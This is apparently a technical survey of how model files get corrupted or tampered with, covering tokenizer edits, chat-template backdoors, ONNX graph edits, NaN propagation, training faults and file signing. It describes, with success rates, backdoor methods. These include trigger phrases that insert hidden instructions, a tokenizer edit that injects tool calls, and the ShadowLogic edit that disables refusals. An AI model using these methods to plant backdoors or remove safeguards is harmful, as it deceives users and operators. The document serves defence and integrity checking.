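| Distance in tokens | Correct angle | Wrong angle | Correct contribution | Wrong contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8° | 5.7° | 1.000 | 0.995 |
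| 100 | 8.1° | 57.3° | 0.990 | 0.540 |
| 1,000 | 81.0° | 573.0° | 0.156 | −0.839 |

The error in the angle is proportional to the distance. In this pair it is harmless between neighboring words, but at 1,000 tokens it exceeds a full turn and the contribution has the wrong sign. Pair 0 stays correct at every distance because any base raised to the power 0 is 1. Some of the faster pairs go wrong sooner. Pair 6 is off by 74° at 10 tokens, so this mistake would probably damage short texts too.

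A smaller change would be harder to notice. With a base of 450,000 instead of 500,000, no pair is off by more than 1.7° at 10 tokens, but the worst is off by 170° at 1,000 tokens. A benchmark of short questions could easily miss this, while a user with a long document might get worse answers. How much worse depends on how heavily the model relies on the affected pairs, which cannot be determined from the angles alone.

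### Altered tokenizers

A tokenizer's vocabulary is often a plain text file that pairs strings with integers, so changing it takes only a text editor. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example from the tokenizer of the BERT language model, in which "deny" is 9772 and "allow" is 3499. If someone changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as "allow all unauthorized users". Common loading software doesn't check whether two strings share an integer. Changing how integers are converted back to strings can also corrupt the output, so that the tokenizer prints "allow" when the model correctly outputs the integer for "deny".

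The idea of attacking a model through its tokenizer dates back to at least 2023, when *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* proposed replacing the tokenizer with one that treats chosen words differently and handles all other text as before.

The risk is greater when a program acts on the model's output. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, published by the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed single strings in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4. One edit replaced "://" with a longer string that sent every web address the model wrote through another server. A second turned "ls", a command that lists files, into one that deletes a file. The third replaced the bracket that closes a list of tool calls, the model's requests to run other programs, with a string containing an additional call. Every time the agent used a tool, it also ran the attacker's command.

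Divyanshu demonstrated these edits but did not measure success rates. The substitution is a table lookup, so it happens every time the model produces the altered token. It is uncertain how often a model would produce that token in ordinary work, because it can sometimes produce the same text with other tokens. The change would also spread to any model derived from the altered one, since fine-tuning normally keeps the old vocabulary.

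### Altered chat templates

Researchers have measured the effects of altered templates more thoroughly. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates in GGUF files. The new lines search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, they put a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, where the operator's instructions normally go. Otherwise, the template produces exactly the same prompt as the original.

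In the main experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked 18 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. One altered model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

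If a benchmark does not contain the trigger, the model receives the same prompt and has the same weights, so the scores can differ only because of randomness in the run.

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a particular web address in the answer. The models never did so without both the altered template and the trigger. With both, they included the address openly in about 90% of answers, hid it in an HTML comment in 81%, and encoded it in 67%. Results were similar in four different programs for running models, which is expected because each program builds the same prompt from the template.

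The attack also worked on agents, though its success varied more between models. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the triggered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%, but Qwen3-8B in 19%. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower figure to its long reasoning, in which it often concentrated on the user's task alone or ran out of tokens. Without the trigger, the attack's success rate was at most 0.8% for all three models.

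Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, used a simpler method. Their template adds the same hidden instruction to every prompt: if the text contains the trigger, assign it to a chosen class. The model has to look for the trigger itself, so success depends on how well it follows instructions. They tested six open models on five classification tasks. Each test set contained the classes in equal numbers, so a model that ignored the trigger and classified everything correctly would still appear to succeed in one case out of the number of classes. With the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger, the results on two of the tasks were:

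| Model | News topics, 4 classes (chance 25%) | Amazon products, 6 classes (chance 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.97% | 35.58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.52% | 46.33% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 78.32% | 47.25% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71.95% | 78.83% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.37% | 30.66% |
| Mistral-Small | 49.37% | 16.58% |

On the Amazon task, the instruction had no visible effect on Mistral-Small. It was in every prompt, so it could also disrupt normal work. Without the trigger, Mistral-Small's spam-detection accuracy fell from 77.25% to 51.75%, barely better than guessing, though most other results changed little. A benchmark could therefore catch some of these templates, but not templates that check for the trigger themselves.

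Neither kind of template set off Hugging Face's automatic scans. Those scans look for malware and unsafe code, and an altered template contains only ordinary text and conditions.

### An edited computation graph

Attackers can also put a backdoor in an ONNX file, because the file includes the model's computation graph, or list of operations. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) edited the graphs of Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B so that a secret phrase would switch off the models' refusals.

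They began with 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones that the models refused. For each layer, they averaged the internal vectors for each set and measured the distance between the two averages. They chose the layer with the largest distance, took the direction from one average to the other, and scaled it to a suitable length. Earlier research had found that a single direction of this kind largely controls whether a model refuses.

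The edit stores this vector as a constant in the graph and adds operations after the normalization steps in the model's layers. When the phrase appears, these operations use the vector to adjust the layer's output, and the graph removes the phrase from the input. The graph also leaves a marker in the model's working memory, so the adjustment continues while the model writes its answer. Without the phrase, the values pass through unchanged. The researchers disguised the condition as a matrix multiplication to make it harder to find.

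On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. The edited models took about 1.2% longer to respond, which few users would notice. Schulz and colleagues describe the edited models' ordinary answers as visually indistinguishable from the original models' but report no benchmark scores for them.

A checksum of the weights cannot detect this edit because the original weight tensors are unchanged. In a large ONNX model, even a digest of the whole separate weight file could match the publisher's while the main file contains the backdoor, but a digest of the main file would change.

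Graphs can also change by accident. According to Schulz and colleagues, a 2025 study by Louloudakis and Rajan tested a tool that simplifies ONNX graphs on more than 500 models. About 9.2% of the optimizations crashed or produced an invalid model, which a user would notice at once. But nearly 30% of the classification networks still ran with a different accuracy.

### Bit flips in compiled models

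Some developers compile a model, translating its graph into machine code for a particular processor. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a single bit of that code flips. They compiled small image models with two compilers, Amazon's TVM and Meta's Glow, and tested the bits of the resulting code one at a time. They called a bit in a classifier vulnerable if flipping it reduced the model to random guessing without crashing it.

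About 2% of the bits in the 16 programs were vulnerable, an average of 16,599 per program. In one example, a bit flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 87.2% to 11.0% on a ten-class task. Galil and colleagues found that image classifiers tolerate random sign flips in their weights far better.

A bit flip in the code does so much harm because the program runs the same few instructions repeatedly. In one case, a flip destroyed the instruction that sets where each thread, or parallel part of the program, writes its results. All the threads then wrote to the same place, and most of the layer's output was lost. Other flips made a loop end early or skipped part of a calculation. Quantization, which tends to protect weights against bit flips, gave little protection against flips in the code.

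An attacker can find these bits without knowing the weights, because many of them are vulnerable in every program with the same structure. The researchers trained their own copies on random noise and searched those for vulnerable bits. About 70% of the bits they found also worked on the target, compared with 2% of bits chosen at random. They then attacked nine programs with Rowhammer, which flips bits by rapidly accessing neighboring rows of a memory chip. They needed 1.4 attempts on average to reduce a model to guessing, and caused no crashes.

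Those attacks changed only the copy in memory. During the search, though, the researchers flipped bits by editing the program files, so someone with write access could do the same damage to a stored copy. Glow keeps the weights in a separate file, which would still match its digest. Anyone who used the model would notice the damage, but a user who had checked only the weights would have good reason to look for the fault elsewhere.

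### Protecting the whole artifact

A check of the weights alone would miss every change described in this section, so the check must cover the whole artifact. For a Safetensors model, that includes the configuration, tokenizer and template files that accompany the weights. A digest of a complete GGUF file covers all of these, but a tool that compares only the file's tensors does not. For an ONNX model, the check must cover both the main file and the separate weight file. It must also apply to the copy that the software loads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker swap a configuration in the 0.3 seconds between check and load.

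Most models rely on shared libraries for their arithmetic, so their behavior depends on more than the complete artifact. *ObfusBFA* (2025), a paper on defenses against bit flips, cites an attack in which flipping one bit in a shared library can disrupt every model that uses the library.

Checking more files also turns up more harmless differences. Comparing a chat template with the publisher's would expose the lines that Fogel and colleagues added, but they note that companies often edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules. The comparison would flag those edits too, so someone would have to read each change to decide whether it was malicious.

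## What NaN and infinity do to a model

A single NaN or infinity among billions of weights can make a model fail on every input or might cause no trouble for months, depending on which tensor contains it.

### Bit patterns and rules

A floating-point value is non-finite if its exponent bits are all 1. It is an infinity if its fraction bits are all 0, and a NaN otherwise. In BF16, for example, 0 11111111 0000000 (sign, exponent, fraction) is positive infinity and 0 11111111 1000000 is a NaN. BF16 has 254 NaN bit patterns and FP16 has 2,046, but most software treats all NaN patterns alike.

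An infinity usually comes from overflow, when a result is too large for the format, or from dividing a nonzero number by zero. A NaN comes from an operation with no defined answer, such as 0/0, ∞ − ∞, ∞/∞ or 0 × ∞.

Infinities can disappear in later arithmetic, since 1/∞ = 0, but NaNs almost never do. For example, NaN + 1 and 0 × NaN are both NaN. The few exceptions include some power functions, which return 1 for any value raised to the power 0, and some maximum functions, which ignore a NaN and return the other value.

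Every ordered comparison (<, >, ≤ or ≥) with a NaN is false. A NaN isn't equal to itself either, so a program can detect one by testing whether *x* ≠ *x*. Two pieces of code that agree on all ordinary numbers can therefore treat a NaN differently. ReLU written as "*x* if *x* > 0, otherwise 0" turns a NaN into 0 and hides it, while "0 if *x* < 0, otherwise *x*" passes the NaN on. For the same reason, a file scanner that rejects every weight above 100 will accept a NaN.

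### One flipped bit

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a BF16 weight can produce a huge number, an infinity, a NaN or almost zero, depending on the original value:

| Original weight | Bits before | Bits after | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 01111001 0100100 | 0 11111001 0100100 | about 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 1.0 | 0 01111111 0000000 | 0 11111111 0000000 | infinity |
| 1.5 | 0 01111111 1000000 | 0 11111111 1000000 | NaN |
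| 3.0 | 0 10000000 1000000 | 0 00000000 1000000 | about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |

The highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so switching it on multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Weights smaller than 1 (ignoring the sign) stay finite. Weights from 1 up to 2 get the reserved exponent, which turns a weight of exactly 1 into an infinity and the rest into NaNs. Weights of 2 or more already have the bit switched on, so flipping it brings them close to zero.

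Most weights in a language model are well below 1, so flipping a single bit in a stored weight more often produces an enormous finite number than a NaN. The scale factors in normalization layers are more likely to become NaN because many are close to 1.

In FP16 the same flip multiplies a small weight by only 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Weights from 1 up to 2 still become infinities or NaNs.

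*TreeFI* (2026) shows the same dependence in a running network. The researchers flipped one chosen bit in the activations (intermediate values) of ResNet8, a small image classifier, 65,536 times for each of two bit positions. Flipping the same bit had little or no visible effect on accuracy for some ranges of the original value and caused a steep drop for others.

### The path of one NaN through a transformer

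Suppose a model's internal vectors have 4,096 entries, and one weight in the down matrix of an early layer is NaN. Each output of that matrix is a dot product, *yᵢ* = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. The NaN weight appears in only one of these sums, so that output is NaN, even if the matching input *x*ⱼ is 0, and the other 4,095 outputs are correct.

The layer then adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer, so one entry of the stream becomes NaN.

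Normalization spreads the NaN to the whole vector, because it divides every entry by √(*m* + ε), where *m* is the mean of the squared entries. One of those squares is NaN, so *m* is NaN, and so are all 4,096 results.

For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value from this vector, and every entry in all three is NaN. The score *s*ⱼ for attending to token *j* is the dot product of a query and token *j*'s key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, e^(*s*ⱼ)/Σₖ e^(*s*ₖ). One NaN score is enough to make the denominator, and therefore every weight, NaN.

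Later layers cannot recover the information about the prompt that the NaNs have replaced. At the end of the network, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and applies softmax again, and every resulting probability is NaN.

A stored infinity takes one step longer. Multiplying it by a positive input produces an infinite entry in the stream, which makes *m* infinite too. Normalization then turns the finite entries into 0 and the infinite one into ∞/∞, which is NaN. The next matrix multiplication spreads that NaN to all its outputs.

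A huge finite weight can make a model's output useless without producing a NaN. If the flipped weight of 6.8 × 10³⁶ is multiplied by an input of 0.5, the result is 3.4 × 10³⁶, which both BF16 and FP32 can represent. Its square is about 10⁷³, far beyond the limit of either format, so *m* overflows to infinity. Dividing by infinity turns every entry into 0, including the huge one, and the later layers receive only zeros. If the model has no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), the final scores are all 0 and every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The model would then write random tokens, and a check for NaN alone would not detect the fault.

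### Failures that depend on location

A model uses all the weights of its dense layers for every token, so one NaN there ruins every answer. The first user or the first benchmark question will reveal it. Other parts of the model are active only for some inputs:

| Location of one NaN | Inputs that fail |
|---|---|
| Weight in a dense layer | All |
| Embedding of a rare token, used only for input | Those that contain the token |
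| Embedding of a rare token, also used for output | All |
| Weight in one expert | Those with a token that selects the expert |
| Router that selects the experts | All |
| Quantization scale in a dense layer | All |

The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model reads a row only when its token appears. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens. If the token with the damaged row appears once in a million tokens on average, the benchmark has about a 90% chance of missing it. Once that token appears, it ruins the rest of the conversation, because software normally keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache) and every later token attends to them.

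Some models also use the token embedding table to compute the output scores. A NaN in one token's row then makes that token's score NaN at every step. Softmax divides by a sum that includes this score, so the model fails on all inputs, however rare the token is.

How long a NaN in an expert stays hidden depends on how often the model selects that expert. Suppose a layer has 256 experts, uses 8 for each token and selects them all equally often. A 100-token prompt then has a 96% chance of reaching the damaged one. If the damaged expert handles only one token in 100,000, the chance is 0.1%. These figures assume that the software skips the experts that aren't selected. If it ran them all and multiplied the unselected experts' results by zero, every input would fail.

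In a quantized file, the scales can be NaN but the integers cannot, because every bit pattern of an integer stands for an ordinary number. A NaN in a Q4_0 scale turns all 32 weights in its block into NaNs, including any that should be 0, and a NaN in the top-level scale of a K-quant does the same to 256 weights. The extra NaNs usually make little difference to the model, because a block normally lies within one row of the matrix and contributes to only one output, which a single NaN weight would already have made NaN.

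### Why a mask may not contain a NaN

Attention uses masks to ignore certain tokens. A causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, and a padding mask excludes the filler that software adds to make several texts the same length. Whether a mask confines a NaN to the token where it started depends on the code.

Software often masks a token by adding −∞ to its score, which gives the token a weight of zero because e^(−∞) = 0. If the score is NaN, however, adding −∞ leaves it NaN. Replacing the score with −∞ does produce a weight of zero, but attention then multiplies that weight by the token's value vector, and 0 × NaN is NaN. The NaN spreads unless the software skips the masked token entirely or overwrites its values.

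vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, had a bug of this kind. In a patch from early 2026, *Zero freed SSM cache blocks on GPU*, the contributor vadiklyutiy (2026) explains that some models, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, share memory between layers that use 32-bit numbers and attention layers that use 8 or 16 bits. When an attention layer takes over a block of memory, the bits left in it can happen to form a NaN in the smaller format. If those bits are random and the new format is FP16, about one value in 32 will be a NaN. Several attention routines excluded unused positions by multiplying them by zero, which left the NaNs in place. The patch clears the memory first.

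vLLM's documentation describes a similar precaution in the step that merges partial attention results. A partial result with no tokens to attend to is undefined and may contain leftover NaNs. The software gives it a weight of zero and also overwrites it with zeros, because multiplying NaN by zero still gives NaN.

### What users see

When all the probabilities are NaN, the symptom depends on how the program picks a token. Some programs check the probabilities first and stop with an error. A program that always takes the highest-scoring token may start with the first token in the vocabulary and switch whenever it finds a higher score. Every such comparison with NaN is false, so the program never switches and outputs the first token repeatedly.

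A program that samples tokens at random may draw a number between 0 and 1 and add up the probabilities until the total exceeds that number. If the probabilities are NaN, the total never exceeds it, so the program reaches the end of the vocabulary and returns the last token or whatever fallback its programmer chose.

Modular's *Accuracy issues*, a guide to the company's model-serving software, lists gibberish and a sudden collapse in quality as the usual signs of NaNs and infinities, with nothing in the logs to show where they came from. Modular offers an optional check that looks for these values after each group of operations and names the group that produced them. Without this check, a user has little evidence of the cause, since a wrong number type or a badly wrong rotary base can also produce gibberish.

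### NaNs computed from finite weights

A model can produce NaNs even if every weight in its file is finite. Searching the file for non-finite values will find NaNs stored there but not ones computed when the model runs.

Overflow is a common cause of infinities and NaNs. In FP16, 300 × 300 becomes infinity because 90,000 exceeds the format's maximum of 65,504. A later subtraction or normalization can turn the infinity into a NaN. BF16 rounds the same product to 90,112, which is slightly inaccurate but harmless.

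Masks can also create NaNs. A developer's question, *Nothing to attend to after combining the causal mask and the padding*, describes a two-token text padded to three tokens, with the padding at the start. The causal mask allows the first position to attend only to itself, and the padding mask blocks that. All its scores are then −∞, so softmax computes 0/0, which gives NaN regardless of the weights.

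Leftover data in memory is another source of NaNs, as in the problem that vadiklyutiy's patch addresses. A second patch, which vLLM (2026) reviewed that March, deals with batches padded to a fixed size. The attention routine skipped the empty slots and left old data in their outputs, and any NaNs in that data could spread.

A NaN that arises during computation may disappear with a different software version, number type or batch size, while one stored in the weights stays in the file. But an intermittent failure doesn't rule out a stored NaN, because the damaged weight may belong to a rare token or a seldom-used expert.

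### The MiniMax-M2.7 files

In April 2026, several people who had converted MiniMax-M2.7 to GGUF found that some of their files produced NaNs in a routine test. The mixture-of-experts model has 230 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them for each token. According to Unsloth's guide *MiniMax-M2.7*, the original takes up 457 GB, so most users need a quantized copy.

The test measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text, with lower values being better. If the model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *N* is the number of tokens. The program splits the text into chunks and reports a running result, so a NaN in one chunk makes every later figure NaN. The uploader QuantPasture reported NaNs from the Q4_K_M version of the model and announced that version's withdrawal in a note dated April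 12 on its page *MiniMax-M2.7-GGUF*.

Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, investigated and posted its results under Unsloth's *MiniMax-M2.7-GGUF*. The post opens with the claim that the problem affects "21%-38% of all GGUFs on Hugging Face". Its own counts are much narrower. They cover three accounts' conversions of this one model:

| Account | Versions counted | Versions with NaNs | Share |
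|---|---|---|---|
| bartowski | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| Unsloth | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| AesSedai | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three shares (Unsloth rounded its own 21.7% to 21% in one place and 22% in another). In total, 16 of 53 versions failed, or 30%. Nobody sampled GGUF files of other models, so these counts don't show how common failures are on Hugging Face as a whole. A news summary, *MiniMax M2.7 GGUF Investigation Reveals NaN Issues*, still applied the range to GGUF files "across the Hugging Face ecosystem".

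In 15 of the 16 versions, the NaNs began at chunk 32 of the test text. The other version, bartowski's IQ1_S, failed at chunk 311. Unsloth traced the chunk-32 failures to one tensor, blk.61.ffn_down_exps, which contains the down matrices of the experts in the model's last layer. The test failed if this tensor was in Q4_K or Q5_K format, but not if it was in IQ4_XS, IQ3_XXS or a smaller format of the same family.

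More compression did not mean more failures. Unsloth's Q4_K_XL version produced NaNs, while its much smaller Q2_K_XL version did not. A file named after one format often stores some tensors in another, which may be why bartowski's IQ3_XXS version failed even though Unsloth found the IQ3_XXS format safe for the tensor.

Storing the tensor with more bits solved the problem in at least one case. On April 15, QuantPasture uploaded a new Q4_K_M version with this tensor in Q6_K. Its perplexity was 7.95, about 1.1% worse than the original model's. *MiniMax M2.7 Greg Knee GGUF* also stores the tensor in Q6_K as a precaution.

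It is not known whether any of the failing files contained a stored NaN. Neither Unsloth nor QuantPasture reported finding one, and neither described searching the stored scales. The 31 normal chunks before the failure do not rule out a stored NaN, because a NaN in an expert would have no effect until the router sent a token to that expert.

Conversions from three accounts failed at the same chunk, which suggests that something in that part of the text triggered a computed NaN. It may, for example, have produced an unusually large activation, which then overflowed in the code for some formats. A fault in a shared conversion tool could also have put a NaN in the same expert each time, but that seems less likely. Unsloth blames overflow in llama.cpp near the top of its post, but later says that it does not know the exact cause and that the failure "could be a fluke".

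Another uploader's result fits the overflow explanation without proving it. In *MiniMax-M2.7-GGUF (229B MoE)*, a Q3_K_L version completed the perplexity test on an Apple computer with a score of 8.44, while bartowski's Q3_K_L version had failed. The different hardware might have avoided the overflow, or the two files may have stored the critical tensor in different formats. Anyone who still has one of the failing files could settle the question by converting the tensor back to ordinary numbers and counting the NaNs and infinities. If overflow was the cause, the count would be zero, and a search for NaNs before publication would have found none in any of the files.

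The failing files may have worked well in ordinary use. Unsloth reported that they did fine on other measures, including KL divergence from the original model, although QuantPasture's first Q4_K_M version had produced NaNs on that measure too. Gibberish could also have come from version 13.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, which was garbling the output of some heavily compressed versions of many models. According to Unsloth, more than 50 people confirmed that going back to an earlier version fixed the problem.

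### Bit flips in a running model

Researchers study hardware faults by flipping bits on purpose and measuring the result, a method called fault injection. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tasks. In their main tests, each trial flipped one random bit in a weight or an activation while the model was answering. Average accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any task, so most single flips did no visible harm.

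The exception was the highest exponent bit. With the Phi model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, flipping this bit in an FP16 activation reduced accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%. Flips of the other 15 bits left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. The upper end of that range is above the fault-free score, so it probably reflects chance. Huang and colleagues did not count NaNs, so their results do not show how much of the drop came from NaNs and how much from huge finite numbers.

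The models often recovered from finite errors. Later layers tended to dilute a fault in an early or middle layer, and accuracy fell most when the fault was in the last three or four layers. Galil and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for sign flips in stored weights, which affect every token rather than one calculation. Later layers cannot dilute a NaN in the residual stream, so neither pattern applies to it.

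Huang and colleagues also compared number formats and found that quantized integers recovered best, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. BF16 did worst because eight of its 16 bits are exponent bits, so a random flip is more likely to change a value enormously. Faulty weights affected a mixture-of-experts version of Phi less than the dense version, because it used only 20–30% of its experts on the test questions and faults in the others had no effect. Its router was highly sensitive to faults but made up less than 0.1% of the weights.

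Very low error rates can break a BF16 model. *RangeGuard* (2026) flipped random bits in both weights and activations, with 100 trials at each error rate. Llama-3.2 collapsed in some trials at a rate of one bit in 10 billion, and in most at one in a billion. An 8-billion-parameter BF16 model has 128 billion bits of weights, so the lower rate would flip about 13 of them. Errors in exponent bits alone could be catastrophic at one in a trillion. Errors in the sign and fraction bits had no significant effect until the rate reached one in 100,000.

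Models with integer weights can tolerate far more flips, but they can still collapse. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped 0.03% of the bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. The paper then replayed the faults from some of the failed trials one at a time and found single flips that could wreck the model. The damaged weights were all valid integers, so checking them for NaNs would not have detected the damage.

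Physical attacks can produce many NaNs. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), researchers used electromagnetic pulses to disturb the stored weights of models on embedded hardware. A single pulse turned 1.17–1.30% of the FP32 weights in each tested portion into NaNs, but only about 0.10% of the FP16 weights. It created no infinities in FP32, but some of the weights that stayed finite grew from less than 1 to more than 10³⁰.

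The researchers attribute the lower FP16 figure to the format's shorter exponent, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a shorter exponent makes a random bit pattern more likely to be a NaN. The chance is 3.1% in FP16 and 0.4% in FP32. The result must depend on which bits the pulse tends to change, so it may not hold on other hardware.

### Faulty hardware during training

Hardware faults can also damage a model while its developer is training it. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, meaning wrong results without an error signal. Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

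In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter language model in BF16 for 1,000 steps. In one step in ten, they flipped a chosen bit in the inputs to some matrix multiplications. Flipping any of the three highest exponent bits led to NaNs when they evaluated the model. Flipping either of the next two exponent bits increased its loss, and flipping any of the other 11 bits made no noticeable difference.

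A NaN during training did not always cause lasting damage. In a second experiment, Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into one multiplication routine at a time. Nearly all the routines produced NaNs when the highest bit flipped. But the final loss rose almost exclusively when the fault was in the backward pass, which computes the gradients that update the weights, rather than in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. The team also found that repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update largely prevented the damage.

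Real faulty machines also produce NaNs. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, researchers compared training on hardware with known defects to training on healthy hardware, and observed NaNs when they trained larger models on the defective hardware.

The largest of these experiments shows that a fault can make a model worse without producing any NaN. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) carried out 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million). They simulated defects in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then trained the models on 16 healthy GPUs and used software to reproduce, on one of them, only the patterns that the chip's own error detection would miss. The fault rate, the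 share of training steps with an error, ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

They compared each finished model's perplexity with the normal value of 28.54 and counted a difference of more than 1% as a change, since healthy runs varied by up to that much. For GPT-2 Small, the results by number format were:

| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
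| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Runs in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, crashed most often but almost never produced a finished model with altered perplexity. FP16 runs crashed least often and produced the most models with altered perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats, which makes a large error more likely to overflow and stop the run. That may explain the FP8 results, but not those for BF16, which has a far wider range than FP16 and whose runs still crashed more often.

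Some runs produced occasional NaNs and recovered. In others, NaNs were so frequent that training stalled and the loss kept rising. A third group degraded without any NaNs because the errors were large enough to push the weights in a worse direction but small enough to stay finite. These runs finished normally with a higher loss. In a fourth group, the loss looked normal but the weights had drifted away from those of a healthy run. In a follow-up test of GPT-2 Medium in BF16, models from this fourth group scored lower than healthy ones on two language tasks.

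Most training software checks the loss for NaNs and infinities. If it finds one, it skips the update and reduces a scaling factor that helps keep small gradients from rounding to zero in low precision. Tyagi and colleagues ran the experiments with and without this check. In FP16 and BF16, it prevented many crashes and reduced the number of badly degraded models, but it did not eliminate them, because it does not respond to finite errors. In FP16, some runs finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal.

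The percentages depend on the fault rates the researchers chose, so they do not show how often real training runs suffer this kind of damage. At rates of 1% or less, perplexity was indistinguishable from normal. Both models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger one had more altered runs in FP16 (13.8% versus 11.0%), so it is unclear what would happen in a model a thousand times larger. If a developer did publish a model from a silently degraded run, every weight in the file would be finite, and every download would match the publisher's copy exactly.

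## Hashes and signatures as proof of unchanged files

A digest, or hash, is a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes. Anyone who has a trustworthy digest of a file can detect a change to any part of it, including a weight, a chat template or a computation graph. A signature adds evidence of who vouched for those bytes, but neither a digest nor a signature shows that the model behaves well.

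### Three separate claims

*Integrity* means that the bytes match a reference. *Authenticity* means that the reference came from a particular person or organization. *Safety* means that the model does no harm in use. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026), which describes a Python tool for checking saved models before loading them, distinguishes these properties because each needs different evidence.

A matching digest shows only that a file matches the digest the user has, which an attacker may have supplied. A valid signature shows who signed the file, but not whether it is safe. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT in its own name, and the signature would have passed every check. Conversely, even a harmless edit to a chat template makes an integrity check fail.

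### How a digest works

SHA-256, a common hash function, pads the file and splits it into blocks of 64 bytes. It combines the first block with a fixed starting value, combines the result with the second block, and so on to the end. The last result is the digest, a 256-bit number usually written as 64 characters.

Flipping the last bit of one BF16 weight gives a completely different digest, even though the weight may change by less than 1%. Reordering the neurons in a layer also changes the digest, although the model computes the same function. A mismatch therefore proves that the file changed, but not how much, why or with what effect.

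Cryptographers designed the hash function so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest. Finding one by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts (roughly 10⁷⁷), so in practice an attacker will replace the digest instead.

### A digest stored beside the file

An intruder who can replace a model in a repository can usually also replace a digest stored there. The new file then matches the new digest and passes the check.

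Dhekne tested this attack and seven others on Modelstamp. The tool saves a small text file, called a manifest, next to the model. The manifest contains the model's SHA-256 digest and some details about the software. The user can also protect the manifest with an HMAC, a value computed from the manifest and a secret key. Someone without the key can't produce a valid HMAC for an altered manifest.

| Change to the saved files | Result |
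|---|---|
| Model altered, manifest left alone | Rejected |
| Model and unprotected manifest both replaced | Accepted |
| Digest in the unprotected manifest altered | Rejected |
| Model's description in the unprotected manifest altered | Accepted |
| Protected pair replaced with an unprotected pair | Rejected |
| Pair replaced with one made with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| Pair replaced by someone who has the shared key | Accepted |
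| Older protected pair put back | Accepted |

All eight results matched Dhekne's predictions. They confirm that the tool works as designed, but because she chose the cases, they don't measure how many real attacks it would stop.

Modelstamp rejected the unprotected pair. Software has to do this, because otherwise an attacker can leave out the HMAC. The older pair passed because an HMAC doesn't indicate which version is current. An attacker could therefore bring back a model with a fault that the publisher has since fixed.

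An HMAC is also unsuitable for public downloads, because the key that checks an HMAC can create one too. If a publisher gave the key to every user, any user could forge the publisher's files.

### Signing a manifest

A publisher creates a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't create signatures.

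A published model usually consists of several files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if the publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine validly signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could pair new weights with an older version's configuration that had a different rotary base. Each signature would be valid, but the model would calculate its attention scores incorrectly.

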